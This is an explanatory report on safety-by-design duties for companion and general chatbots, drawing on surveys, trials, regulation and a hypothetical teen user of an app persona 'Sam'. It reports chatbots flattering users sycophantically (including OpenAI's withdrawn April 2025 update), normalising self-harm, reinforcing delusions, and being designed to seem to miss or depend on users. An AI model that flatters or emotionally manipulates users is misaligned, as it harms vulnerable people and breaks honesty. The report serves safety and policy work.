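# Safety-by-design duties for consumer AI chatbots and companion applications

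## What companion chatbots are and what a duty to make them safe means

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's consumer chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they receive. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer the chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, usually with a persona (a name, a history, a way of talking) and a memory of the user. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are assistants for many tasks, from homework to tax questions, though plenty of people also confide in them. The provider is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether it trained the model itself or licenses one from another company.

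Conversations with these products can be long, private and emotional, and some users have come to serious harm, so legislators and regulators have started to ask what a provider should do before anyone gets hurt. The answer is usually called safety by design, which means identifying and reducing foreseeable harm while designing the product, instead of reacting afterwards. The idea is older than the current chatbots, and what it would require of a chatbot depends on who uses these products for company and how they work internally.

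### Who turns to a chatbot for company

Much of the emotional use of chatbots happens on products that aren't sold for that purpose. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. One in five adults under 30 said they used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Companion apps have far fewer users than the big assistants, with 3% of adults using Character.AI and 44% using ChatGPT.

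A survey from Elon University in North Carolina, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), arrives at a much larger number: 27% of adult internet users. The definition explains most of the gap. It takes in anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for amusement, and 66% of the group had. Only 20% of them had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which works out at about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. Within the group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. (The surveyors recruited people who use general-purpose models, so they will have missed anyone who talks only to a companion app.)

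Some of these users give their chatbot the features that a companion app has built in. In the Elon survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name, 16% had customised its personality and 28% had written instructions for how it should treat them. 31% considered it a friend. The pattern is similar among young people. The Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, helped to survey more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. *AI can be a bridge to care* reports that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not designed for it.

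*Tool or Companion* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) attributes the blurred line between tools and companions to design. Fluent and apparently empathic replies lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being, even when they came to it for something practical, and the models' training rewards replies that seem warm. If that is right, safeguards that cover only products marketed as companions will miss much of the companionship people get from chatbots.

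Estimates of the share of teenagers who turn to chatbots for support range from 12% to nearly two-thirds, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked narrowly about emotional support or advice. The Rithm Project, whose result appears in Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026), asked about personal and relational support. The Jed Foundation's survey of 5,500 school pupils, described in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), included pupils who turn to a chatbot when stressed or overwhelmed, so it would presumably count a boy who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin his grades. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports 37% of children who use AI, which is about 32% of all children. The broadest evidence from outside the United States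 is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, reported in Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US, aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Rithm Project, in Hopelab | US teenagers, 2026 | Personal and relational support | 18% |
| Gallup, in Gault | 16 countries, aged 15–22, 2026 | Companionship | 33% |
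| Common Sense Media | US, aged 9–17, March 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users (48% at ages 16–17) |
| Jed Foundation, in NPR | US pupils, aged 9–17, 2026 | Schoolwork, and also company or help in distress | Nearly two-thirds |

*Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, gives a higher figure, stating that more than 70% of teenagers turn to AI for advice, emotional support and companionship. This figure probably comes from the spring 2025 Common Sense Media survey that Robb presented. In that survey, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, but only 33% used one for social interaction or relationships.

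In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, only 5% of children said they would talk to a chatbot first about feelings or personal problems, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot. Gallup also found that young people who use AI as a companion report more loneliness. These surveys can't establish whether lonely people seek out chatbots or chatbots deepen their loneliness. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest both. Many adults like what they get from AI. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after using it, and 16% said they felt worse. A provider that made its chatbot safe by making it cold would take away something these adults value.

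### One message through the product

A hypothetical companion app has 1,000,000 weekly users, 100,000 of them under 18. A fault that affects one user in a thousand would reach 1,000 people a week, including 100 minors if it affects all ages equally. One of the users under 18 is a 15-year-old girl. At eleven at night, she tells her companion chatbot, "Sam", that nobody would notice if she stopped coming to school.

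She types it into the interface, meaning the screens, buttons and settings she sees. The provider has already decided how to ask her age on the sign-up page, whether to remind her with a label that Sam is a machine, how easily she can find the button for reporting a bad reply, and whether anything on the screen changes after two hours of talk.

Before the model generates a reply, the message may pass through a classifier, a separate model that labels messages or whole conversations, for example as showing suicide risk. Because this message is ambiguous, whether it gets that label depends on the threshold the provider sets. A low threshold identifies more people in danger but also interrupts more people who meant nothing by what they wrote. The provider also decides what a label triggers, which could be an extra instruction to the model, a fixed message with a helpline number, review by a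 person, or nothing.

The underlying model has no information about the girl except what the provider's software sends it for each reply. That text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the provider writes and the user normally does not see. Next come the persona, which makes the replies sound like Sam, and the stored memory, which holds notes from earlier conversations, such as that she fell out with her best friend in March and sleeps badly. The recent conversation and her new message come last. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, persona or memory, often within hours and for every user at once. It also decides what the memory keeps, for how long, and whether the girl can read and delete it. Tonight's message may look like a warning only when read with a note from last week, and a memory that holds only her favourite songs would not include that note.

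The model produces a draft reply from this bundle. Its tendencies come from training, including sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In the Elon survey, 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. The system prompt influences these tendencies but doesn't eliminate them, and a model can drift from its instructions, particularly in a long conversation. A provider that trained its own model can retrain it, which is slow and costly. A provider that rents a model can switch to a different model or version, but otherwise has to make changes in the parts around it.

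A second classifier can check the draft, and the provider's software can then hold it back, request another or replace it with a fixed text. The screen may show Sam's reply alone or with a card showing where to find help. Common Sense Media found that 61% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI had never received information from a chatbot about where to get mental health support, though not all of them will have needed it.

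After she puts the phone down, the software may add a line to the stored memory. The next afternoon, she may get a lock-screen notification, written as if from Sam, asking where she has been. The provider writes that text or has a model write it, and decides when and how often such messages are sent and whether minors get them at all.

### Safety by design

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began work on its Safety by Design initiative in 2018. It wanted companies to consider user safety during development rather than add it after users had been harmed (eSafety Commissioner, 2019). The regulator's current statement, *Safety by Design*, describes the method as "anticipating, detecting and eliminating online harms before they occur" and bases it on three principles.

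Service provider responsibility means that the burden of safety should never fall solely on the user. The steps include making specific people accountable for user safety. In the example app, a named person would be accountable for how the classifier handles a message sent at eleven at night. Other steps include preparing documented risk and impact assessments, and setting up escalation routes and protocols for dealing with police and support services.

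Under the principle of user empowerment and autonomy, the provider should give people tools to manage their own safety, set by default to the most protective level. The girl's account might start with notifications off and let her inspect what the chatbot remembers about her. The provider should also evaluate every feature before release for the risks it poses to different kinds of user. Under transparency and accountability, the provider should publish safety policies that people can easily find and understand, consult outsiders about them, and release yearly figures on reported abuse, along with evidence of whether its safety features work.

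The older way of policing online services is to remove content after a complaint. This makes some sense on a social network, where a harmful post stays up and removing it protects later readers. But a chatbot's reply has only one reader, who has already read it by the time anyone can complain. Complaints are also unreliable, so a provider that waits for them will hear about only a fraction of what goes wrong. Common Sense Media found that 17% of 9- to 17-year-olds who use chatbots had encountered something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Of these, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not.

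The principles fit chatbots imperfectly. eSafety developed them with online platforms in mind, and several steps, such as community guidelines, penalties for violations and a "social contract" at registration, concern how users treat one another. In a companion app, the provider's own product generates the text that most needs control, so those steps are less useful, and risk assessment and evaluation before release matter more.

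### Where an obligation comes from

Julie Inman Grant said in a talk as eSafety Commissioner that "principles themselves do not lead to tangible change." eSafety offers its principles as guidance, and its *Safety by Design foundations* recommends the approach partly as preparation for regulatory compliance. A provider's actual obligations can come from four sources.

The weakest is a voluntary commitment, which the provider can usually change at will. For example, in September 2025, shortly before a US Senate hearing on chatbots and children, OpenAI's chief executive announced parental controls that would alert parents to signs of acute distress, according to CIPPIC.

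Injured people or their families can sue under the general law of negligence and defective products. *Move fast and break people* (Bakir and McStay, 2025) examines the first such suit against Character.AI, which Megan Garcia brought in 2024 after her son's death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI the following year. Courts provide remedies only after the harm, though the prospect of a judgment may influence what other providers build.

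A design duty is a legal obligation to include or exclude a named feature. California adopted such duties in October 2025, when its governor approved a bill that requires notices reminding users that they are talking to a machine and bars companion chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

A statutory duty of care is an obligation to take "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm", according to *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026), which was written for an American advocacy group that wants such a law. Australia's Parliament passed a duty of this kind on 25 November 2026. A regulator, the courts or both can enforce it without waiting for an injured user to sue. The duty does not list specific product features, so if this were the only rule, the provider of the example app would have to work out for itself which harms are foreseeable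 and which precautions are reasonable, and be ready to defend its reasoning.

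## Assessing the risks before the product is built

A provider that has to work out for itself which harms are foreseeable usually does so in a written risk assessment. Before building the product, the provider describes who will use it and for what, including uses it doesn't intend. It lists the hazards, traces each one to a feature, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Then it chooses safety measures, records why they should work, sets a date for reviewing the assessment, and lists the events that would trigger an earlier review. Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations already count assessing safety risks among a provider's reasonable steps, according to *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison.

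OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar cycle of defining the problem, measuring it, checking the definitions with outside experts, reducing the risk and measuring again. But OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for new models only in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched. It could measure those risks in real conversations because millions of people were already using ChatGPT. A provider that hasn't launched yet has to base its estimates on other products and on research.

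### Users and foreseeable uses

The provider of the example app might picture its typical user as an adult who wants someone to chat with in the evening, but some users will be children who enter a false date of birth, and others will be recently bereaved, manic or hearing voices. Someone will ask Sam whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant. The provider can foresee all of this, even though it didn't intend it, because people already use chatbots in these ways.

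Uses also change after people sign up. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for creative play or support and then become strongly attached. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Among the 331 still using chatbots at the second survey, the number who described their use in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. A description of users that is accurate at launch will therefore become less accurate, even if the same people stay.

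### Six groups of hazards

A provider can trace a hazard to its source by adapting the method in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025), which draws arrows from causes to traits of the chatbot and from those traits to harms. For example, a company that optimises for engagement may build a companion whose relationship with the user has no natural end. Users may then feel guilty about leaving, which reduces their control over their own lives. Most of these arrows are hypotheses, as Knox, Bradford and colleagues acknowledge, but they are still useful for planning because each one marks a place where the provider could intervene or look for evidence.

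Encouragement of self-harm includes replies that make it seem normal, as well as replies that openly approve of it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that harm came mostly from caring, curious replies that mirrored the user's feelings without setting any limits, and rarely from hostile ones. If the 15-year-old girl says that nobody would notice her absence, a reply that sympathises and agrees could hurt her more than a clumsy one. The evaluation used only five simulated characters, so it shows how the harm can happen better than how often it does. Omissions also matter. eSafety reported in 2026 that, of four companion services it had questioned (Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI), most failed to refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services.

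Delusions can grow in a similar way. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a model that validates too much reinforces a false belief, and the user returns with a stronger version of it. Stored memory could make the loop worse by carrying the belief into the next conversation as if it were a fact about the user's life.

Likely sources of emotional dependence include the chatbot's persona, its constant availability and messages that prompt the user to return. Companion products are often designed to encourage ongoing interaction, which can lead to overuse, according to eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*.

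Sexual content involving minors can arise when a child ends up in a sexual role-play or when an adult uses the chatbot to produce sexual material about children. Possible causes include weak age checks, user-created personas, and the company's own written policy. Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. A classifier built to enforce such a policy would let those conversations through.

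Any chatbot that answers questions about medicines, diets or violent partners can give harmful advice. Young people are more at risk from it because, according to research that Namvarpour and colleagues review, many teenagers follow a chatbot's guidance without evaluating it critically.

Misuse of intimate data includes leaks, sale, advertising based on what users confide, and a family member reading the chat history. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* recommends that services discourage people from sharing sensitive information unnecessarily. This can conflict with the commercial aim of raising engagement. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start told chatbots more about themselves a year later, so a feature that raises engagement may also increase the amount of intimate data the provider has to protect.

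### How many people are at risk

The best-known figures on frequency come from OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates, but ChatGPT has kept growing. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026. If the rate for suicidal planning or intent has stayed the same, it now means about 1.5 million people a week.

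At a rate of 0.15%, 1,500 of the example app's 1,000,000 weekly users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If minors show such signs at the same rate as adults, 150 of them are under 18. The yearly count would be less than 52 times the weekly count, because many people will show signs in more than one week.

| Hazard | Features to examine first | Starting estimate for the example app |
|---|---|---|
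| Encouragement of self-harm | Persona, classifier threshold, memory | 1,500 users a week with signs of suicidal planning |
| Reinforced delusions | Sycophancy, memory, long sessions | 700 users a week with signs of psychosis or mania |
| Emotional dependence | Notifications, persona, constant availability | 1,500 users a week with signs of heightened attachment |
| Sexual content involving minors | Age checks, content rules, user-made personas | No comparable rate; 100,000 minors use the app |
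| Harmful advice | Model, system prompt | No comparable rate |
| Misuse of intimate data | Memory, chat logs, access rights | No comparable rate; one leak could expose all 1,000,000 users |

The table shows the number of people who may be vulnerable to a harm. It does not show how many of them the chatbot would hurt or help.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where a test that finds most of the sick people will also flag many healthy ones. If a classifier in the example app caught all 1,500 people but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, and the provider would report 2,500 people at risk. OpenAI's experts also agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

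Signs of suicidal planning may well be more common among a companion app's users than among ChatGPT's. Most people use ChatGPT for practical reasons. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. An app that offers a confidant will attract more people who have something painful to confide. They may also stay longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT. But many people use companion apps for fiction, and a classifier may mistake a character's despair for the user's. The provider should therefore plan for a range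 of rates. At three times ChatGPT's rate, 4,500 of the example app's users would show signs of suicidal planning each week.

Companion apps may also behave worse towards vulnerable users than general-purpose models do. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found an average of 15.1 red flags per trial for companion apps, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose models.

A provider has to weigh likelihood together with severity, which includes how bad the harm is, whether it can be undone and how many people it would reach at once. Ranking hazards by frequency alone would rate heavy attachment to Sam and a death equally, at 0.15%, even though the attachment may fade when the user makes a new friend and the death is permanent.

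### Loneliness and dependence over time

Dependence and loneliness develop over weeks or months, so a one-week count of worrying conversations is weak evidence of what causes them. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial in which they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

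Across the groups, people were very slightly less lonely at the end (a regression coefficient of −0.02), but they socialised slightly less with other people (−0.02). Every group used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes. Compared with people who used text, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent (−0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one). These differences were smaller among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who conversed freely, but less dependent.

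The most often quoted result is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04), even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so some participants may have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly. The trial was also very different from a teenager's relationship with Sam, since the average participant was about 40 and used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, and 72% had never used a companion app.

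Zhao and colleagues made the missing comparison with life without a chatbot by blocking more than thirty AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users. The block lasted two weeks for some participants and one day for others, who served as the control group. Loneliness fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also met more people in person, but general well-being did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have requested from AI.

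Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 of a standard deviation, but only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, and those in the two-week group said they were still using AI less. All participants had agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users may have refused. They mostly used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that AI displaces everyday contact than that AI companionship itself does harm.

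The survey by Zhang and colleagues is more relevant to long-term use of companion apps. Of 1,182 Character.AI users surveyed at the start, 439 responded again after an average of 12 months. Those who kept up intensive use, companionship or self-disclosure had lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The indirect effects were small, between −0.02 and −0.03, and use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell whether using Character.AI reduced time with friends or whether people who already spent little time with others used it more.

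Research summarised in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also found that talking to an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, especially when people feel heard, and that structured mental health programmes using one can reduce anxiety. The same review describes longer-term users who turned to a companion because they were lonely and then became more isolated from people offline. Some studies find neither effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

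Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. A survey that asked only whether the app helped would count them as successes.

These studies give a provider good reason to monitor people who use the app heavily for a long time, and to treat lost contact with other people as a harm in its own right, though they do not show that companion apps make most users lonelier. A provider also can't excuse a harmful feature by pointing to users who feel better. Knox and colleagues compare having a companion with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. If the better design would comfort people equally well, the harm from the worse design still counts.

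### What averages and single messages conceal

Suppose the example app makes 990,000 users less lonely by 0.05 points on a four-point scale, and 10,000 users lonelier by a full point. Average loneliness would still fall by about 0.04 points. A provider that looked only at the average would report that the app had succeeded and miss the 10,000 users it had made lonelier.

Figures on time spent have the same weakness. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 2% of the example app's minors used it for that long, that would be 2,000 young people.

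Risks also differ among vulnerable users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated users with different mental health problems and assumes that each problem produces a different risk. A chatbot may confirm the strange beliefs of a person prone to psychosis, whereas a person with insecure attachments may become dependent on it. When the simulated user was manic, certain Grok models became extremely risky, while the other chatbots stayed much safer. A single safety score would hide that difference, so the assessment needs separate entries for groups of users as well as for hazards.

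A reviewer who grades one reply at a time will miss other problems. "I'm always here for you" is a kind thing to read once. After sixty nights in a row, it may be part of the reason why the girl has stopped calling her friends. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, daily time with AI did not predict how much loneliness fell when people gave it up, but the age of their ChatGPT account did: the longer they had had one, the more they gained. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected describe lost sleep and falling grades, which nobody could find by grading a single reply. (These posts cannot show how common such problems are, since the researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess".)

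### Measures, reasons and reviews

Once the provider has identified a hazard's likely cause, it can look for a measure that addresses that cause. For example, the girl gets a lock-screen notification, written in Sam's voice, asking where she has been. The provider could stop sending such messages to minors, limit the hours when it sends them to all users, or replace them with a plain notice that doesn't suggest the companion misses the user. Stopping them for minors is the most reliable of these options, but the company would lose some return visits.

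The provider should write down why it expects the measure to work and what result would prove it wrong. An entry might state that messages in Sam's voice make users feel obliged to reply, that the evidence for this is weak, and that late-night use among minors should fall within four weeks. If late-night use stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the provider should look at other features.

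Written reasons matter because plausible measures can fail. Among heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues, a neutral, professional voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. The researchers suggest that a lack of empathy may be part of the explanation. Making a chatbot more formal, though a natural response to dependence, may therefore not reduce it.

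The first review could come three months after launch, when the provider can replace estimates taken from elsewhere with its own. Another could follow after a year, when some users will have used Sam long enough for slow effects to show. The provider should reassess sooner if there is a serious incident, a different underlying model, a new group of users or a new feature.

Providers also need to reassess risks when they add features meant to improve safety. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, the institute ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections had become worse. After the launch, it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases where it should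 have. Other changes to ChatGPT in those weeks may explain part of the decline, but a provider that relied on its July assessment would have missed the decline whatever the cause.

A new feature can also lower one risk while raising another. If the example app gave Sam an expressive voice, the results of Fang and colleagues would support a lower estimate of the risk of dependence among light users. But in the same trial, about 14% of the expressive voice's messages ignored users' discomfort or need for space, compared with 3% of text messages. The provider would therefore have to reopen its entry on self-harm before releasing the voice.

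## Designing the chatbot's character, memory and engagement features

Once a provider has traced its main hazards to particular features, it has to decide how those features will work. For Sam, that means deciding whether it claims to have feelings, what it remembers, when it writes first, and how it replies when the girl wants to go to bed. Few of these choices are safe or dangerous in themselves. For example, memory helps Sam respond when the girl has had a bad week, but it also makes Sam harder for her to give up.

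### Why a companion feels like someone

Namvarpour and colleagues ended their analysis of teenagers' posts about Character.AI with four design principles, called CARE. "Comprehensive needs" means designing for the reasons people use the app, including loneliness or a missing parent, even if the company sells it as entertainment. "Attachment-awareness" means expecting users to bond with the chatbot and not assuming that they have other people to turn to. "Respectful empathy" means offering support without pretending that it comes from a human. "Ease of exit" means letting users pause or leave without a struggle.

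Two of these researchers later studied a much larger collection. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They could not verify anyone's age, and people who write about their chatbot on Reddit are not typical users.

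They argue from these accounts that a companion feels like a partner in a relationship for three connected reasons. It responds to the user's latest message, it retains a shared history between conversations, and it has a recognisable character that seems to have its own concerns. The latest version of CARE applies the four principles to each of these features. For the shared history, ease of exit means that users can delete memories or start afresh. For the character, it means that the chatbot never shows jealousy or distress when someone leaves. The researchers leave the most important experiment, comparing the same companion with and without these safeguards, to future work.

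Knox and colleagues look for design traits that could do harm and analyse four in detail: a relationship with no natural end, a product the company may withdraw, a chatbot that behaves like an anxious partner, and a chatbot that makes the user feel protective. The last two depend on the chatbot appearing to have feelings, so that appearance is a good place to start.

### Claims to be human or to have feelings

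Suppose the girl asks Sam whether it missed her. "I missed you so much" would please her, but it is false and gives her a reason to feel bad about staying away. Sam could reply that it is a language model and cannot miss anyone. That is true, but Namvarpour and colleagues warn that an impersonal brush-off can deepen a lonely user's isolation. A better reply might be, "I'm an AI, so I don't miss people. But last week you were going to message your best friend. Did you?" The warmth comes from remembering something that matters to her. Namvarpour and colleagues cite a study in which users felt valued when a chatbot recalled a health complaint and asked about it later.

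There is a case for letting a character claim feelings in fiction, since an adult writing a ghost story with a chatbot doesn't want the ghost to keep explaining that it is software. The provider could allow this but bar the chatbot from claiming that anything the user does in real life hurts it. If a user sincerely asks whether Sam is human, the chatbot should answer truthfully, even during a story. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* also recommends that companions truthfully answer questions about their nature and limitations.

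Poor design can lead users to feel that they have to look after the chatbot. One person in the Reddit collection felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post by a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. Some companies encourage these feelings. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes bots programmed to appear to depend on a daily visit. A provider could check its logs for this problem by counting how often users apologise to the chatbot for having been away.

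### Whether "I am an AI" notices reduce dependence

Several American states now require companion apps to remind users every one to three hours that they are talking to a machine. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, said in an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop attachments from forming. The theory behind the reminders is that people become too attached because they forget they are talking to a machine, but according to Campos-Castillo, attached users generally know this already.

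Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human might even encourage them to confide more. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) surveyed 2,400 people about what they had told generative AI. Among those who saw the AI as distinctly non-human and felt that its reasoning resembled their own, the odds of deep self-disclosure were about 11 times those in the baseline group. A machine doesn't gossip or judge, so a reminder could make it feel safer to talk to. But the survey took place at a single time, and this group combined two perceptions, so the result can't show what a reminder would do. More disclosure would be a concern because Zhang and colleagues linked it to less time with other people (a coefficient of −0.15).

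Users may also learn to overlook the notices, as they do website banners, a comparison Subramanian (2026) makes in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports signs of this with disclaimers about the accuracy of AI-generated information. Participants still rated the information as fairly credible, and some trusted it more because the disclaimer seemed honest. That study concerned factual claims, so its findings may not apply to users' affection for a chatbot.

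Reminders could also cause distress. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Campos-Castillo fears that a reminder could push someone in that position towards suicidal thoughts. Nobody has measured how often this happens, if it happens at all.

There seems to be no published trial of repeated AI notices among companion users, so the claim that they reduce dependence is unproven. What people already know about their chatbots also gives reason to doubt it. A notice at the start is still sensible for anyone who is confused about what they are talking to. Long intervals between notices also limit how many people see them. If the example app's 100,000 minors use it as teenagers use ChatGPT, a three-hour reminder would reach fewer than 2,000 of them, because so few chat that long without a break.

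The provider could run the missing trial itself. It would randomly assign consenting adults to see a notice either only at sign-up or every hour, then compare the two groups' emotional dependence after eight weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,570 people in each group, which together make up 0.35% of its 900,000 adult users. It should recruit more than that because some will drop out. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes weekly questions the provider could reuse, such as whether participants felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The trial would also need a rule for stopping early if the notices upset people.

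### Warmth and agreement

People want companion chatbots to be warm, but there is little evidence that a warm chatbot cures loneliness. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 new university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a highly supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. In experiments described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, emotionally intelligent chatbots made people feel closer to the chatbot but less inclined to seek relationships offline. In one of these experiments, participants only watched a demonstration and imagined the chatbot beside them, so the result concerns intentions more than behaviour.

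Sycophancy is a greater danger than warmth, and ordinary training can produce it unintentionally. In this training, people usually compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each reply, and developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The standard formula gives the probability of that choice as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the two replies' scores, so a 55% preference means d is about 0.2. Training that reaches its theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(d/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially flattered users in half its replies would end up doing so in 88%.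 Real training is messier and usually stops short of this point, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later, after users had posted examples of the model lavishly praising bad ideas. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the update had done well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

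The problem has persisted since that update. In the 2026 Elon survey, 35% of users noticed too much agreement. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, says users typically underestimate sycophancy, so that figure may be too low.

A provider that trains its own model can limit the weight of user ratings and reward honest disagreement. One that rents a model can instruct it to disagree and then check whether it does. For example, a tester could describe the girl's quarrel with her best friend twice, first from the girl's side and then from the friend's. If Sam says both times that the user was right and the other girl was unfair, it is siding with whoever is typing. The provider needs to repeat these tests when it makes Sam sound warmer, because research cited by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi found that training a model for warmth can make it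 more sycophantic and less reliable.

### Romantic and sexual role-play

A provider can exclude romance, offer it to adults who ask, or let it vary by character. Exclusion is the easiest rule to explain, but it removes something that many adults want and that can be useful. People in the Reddit collection used romantic conversations to work out what they wanted from a relationship, and one practised with a chatbot before telling a crush about their feelings.

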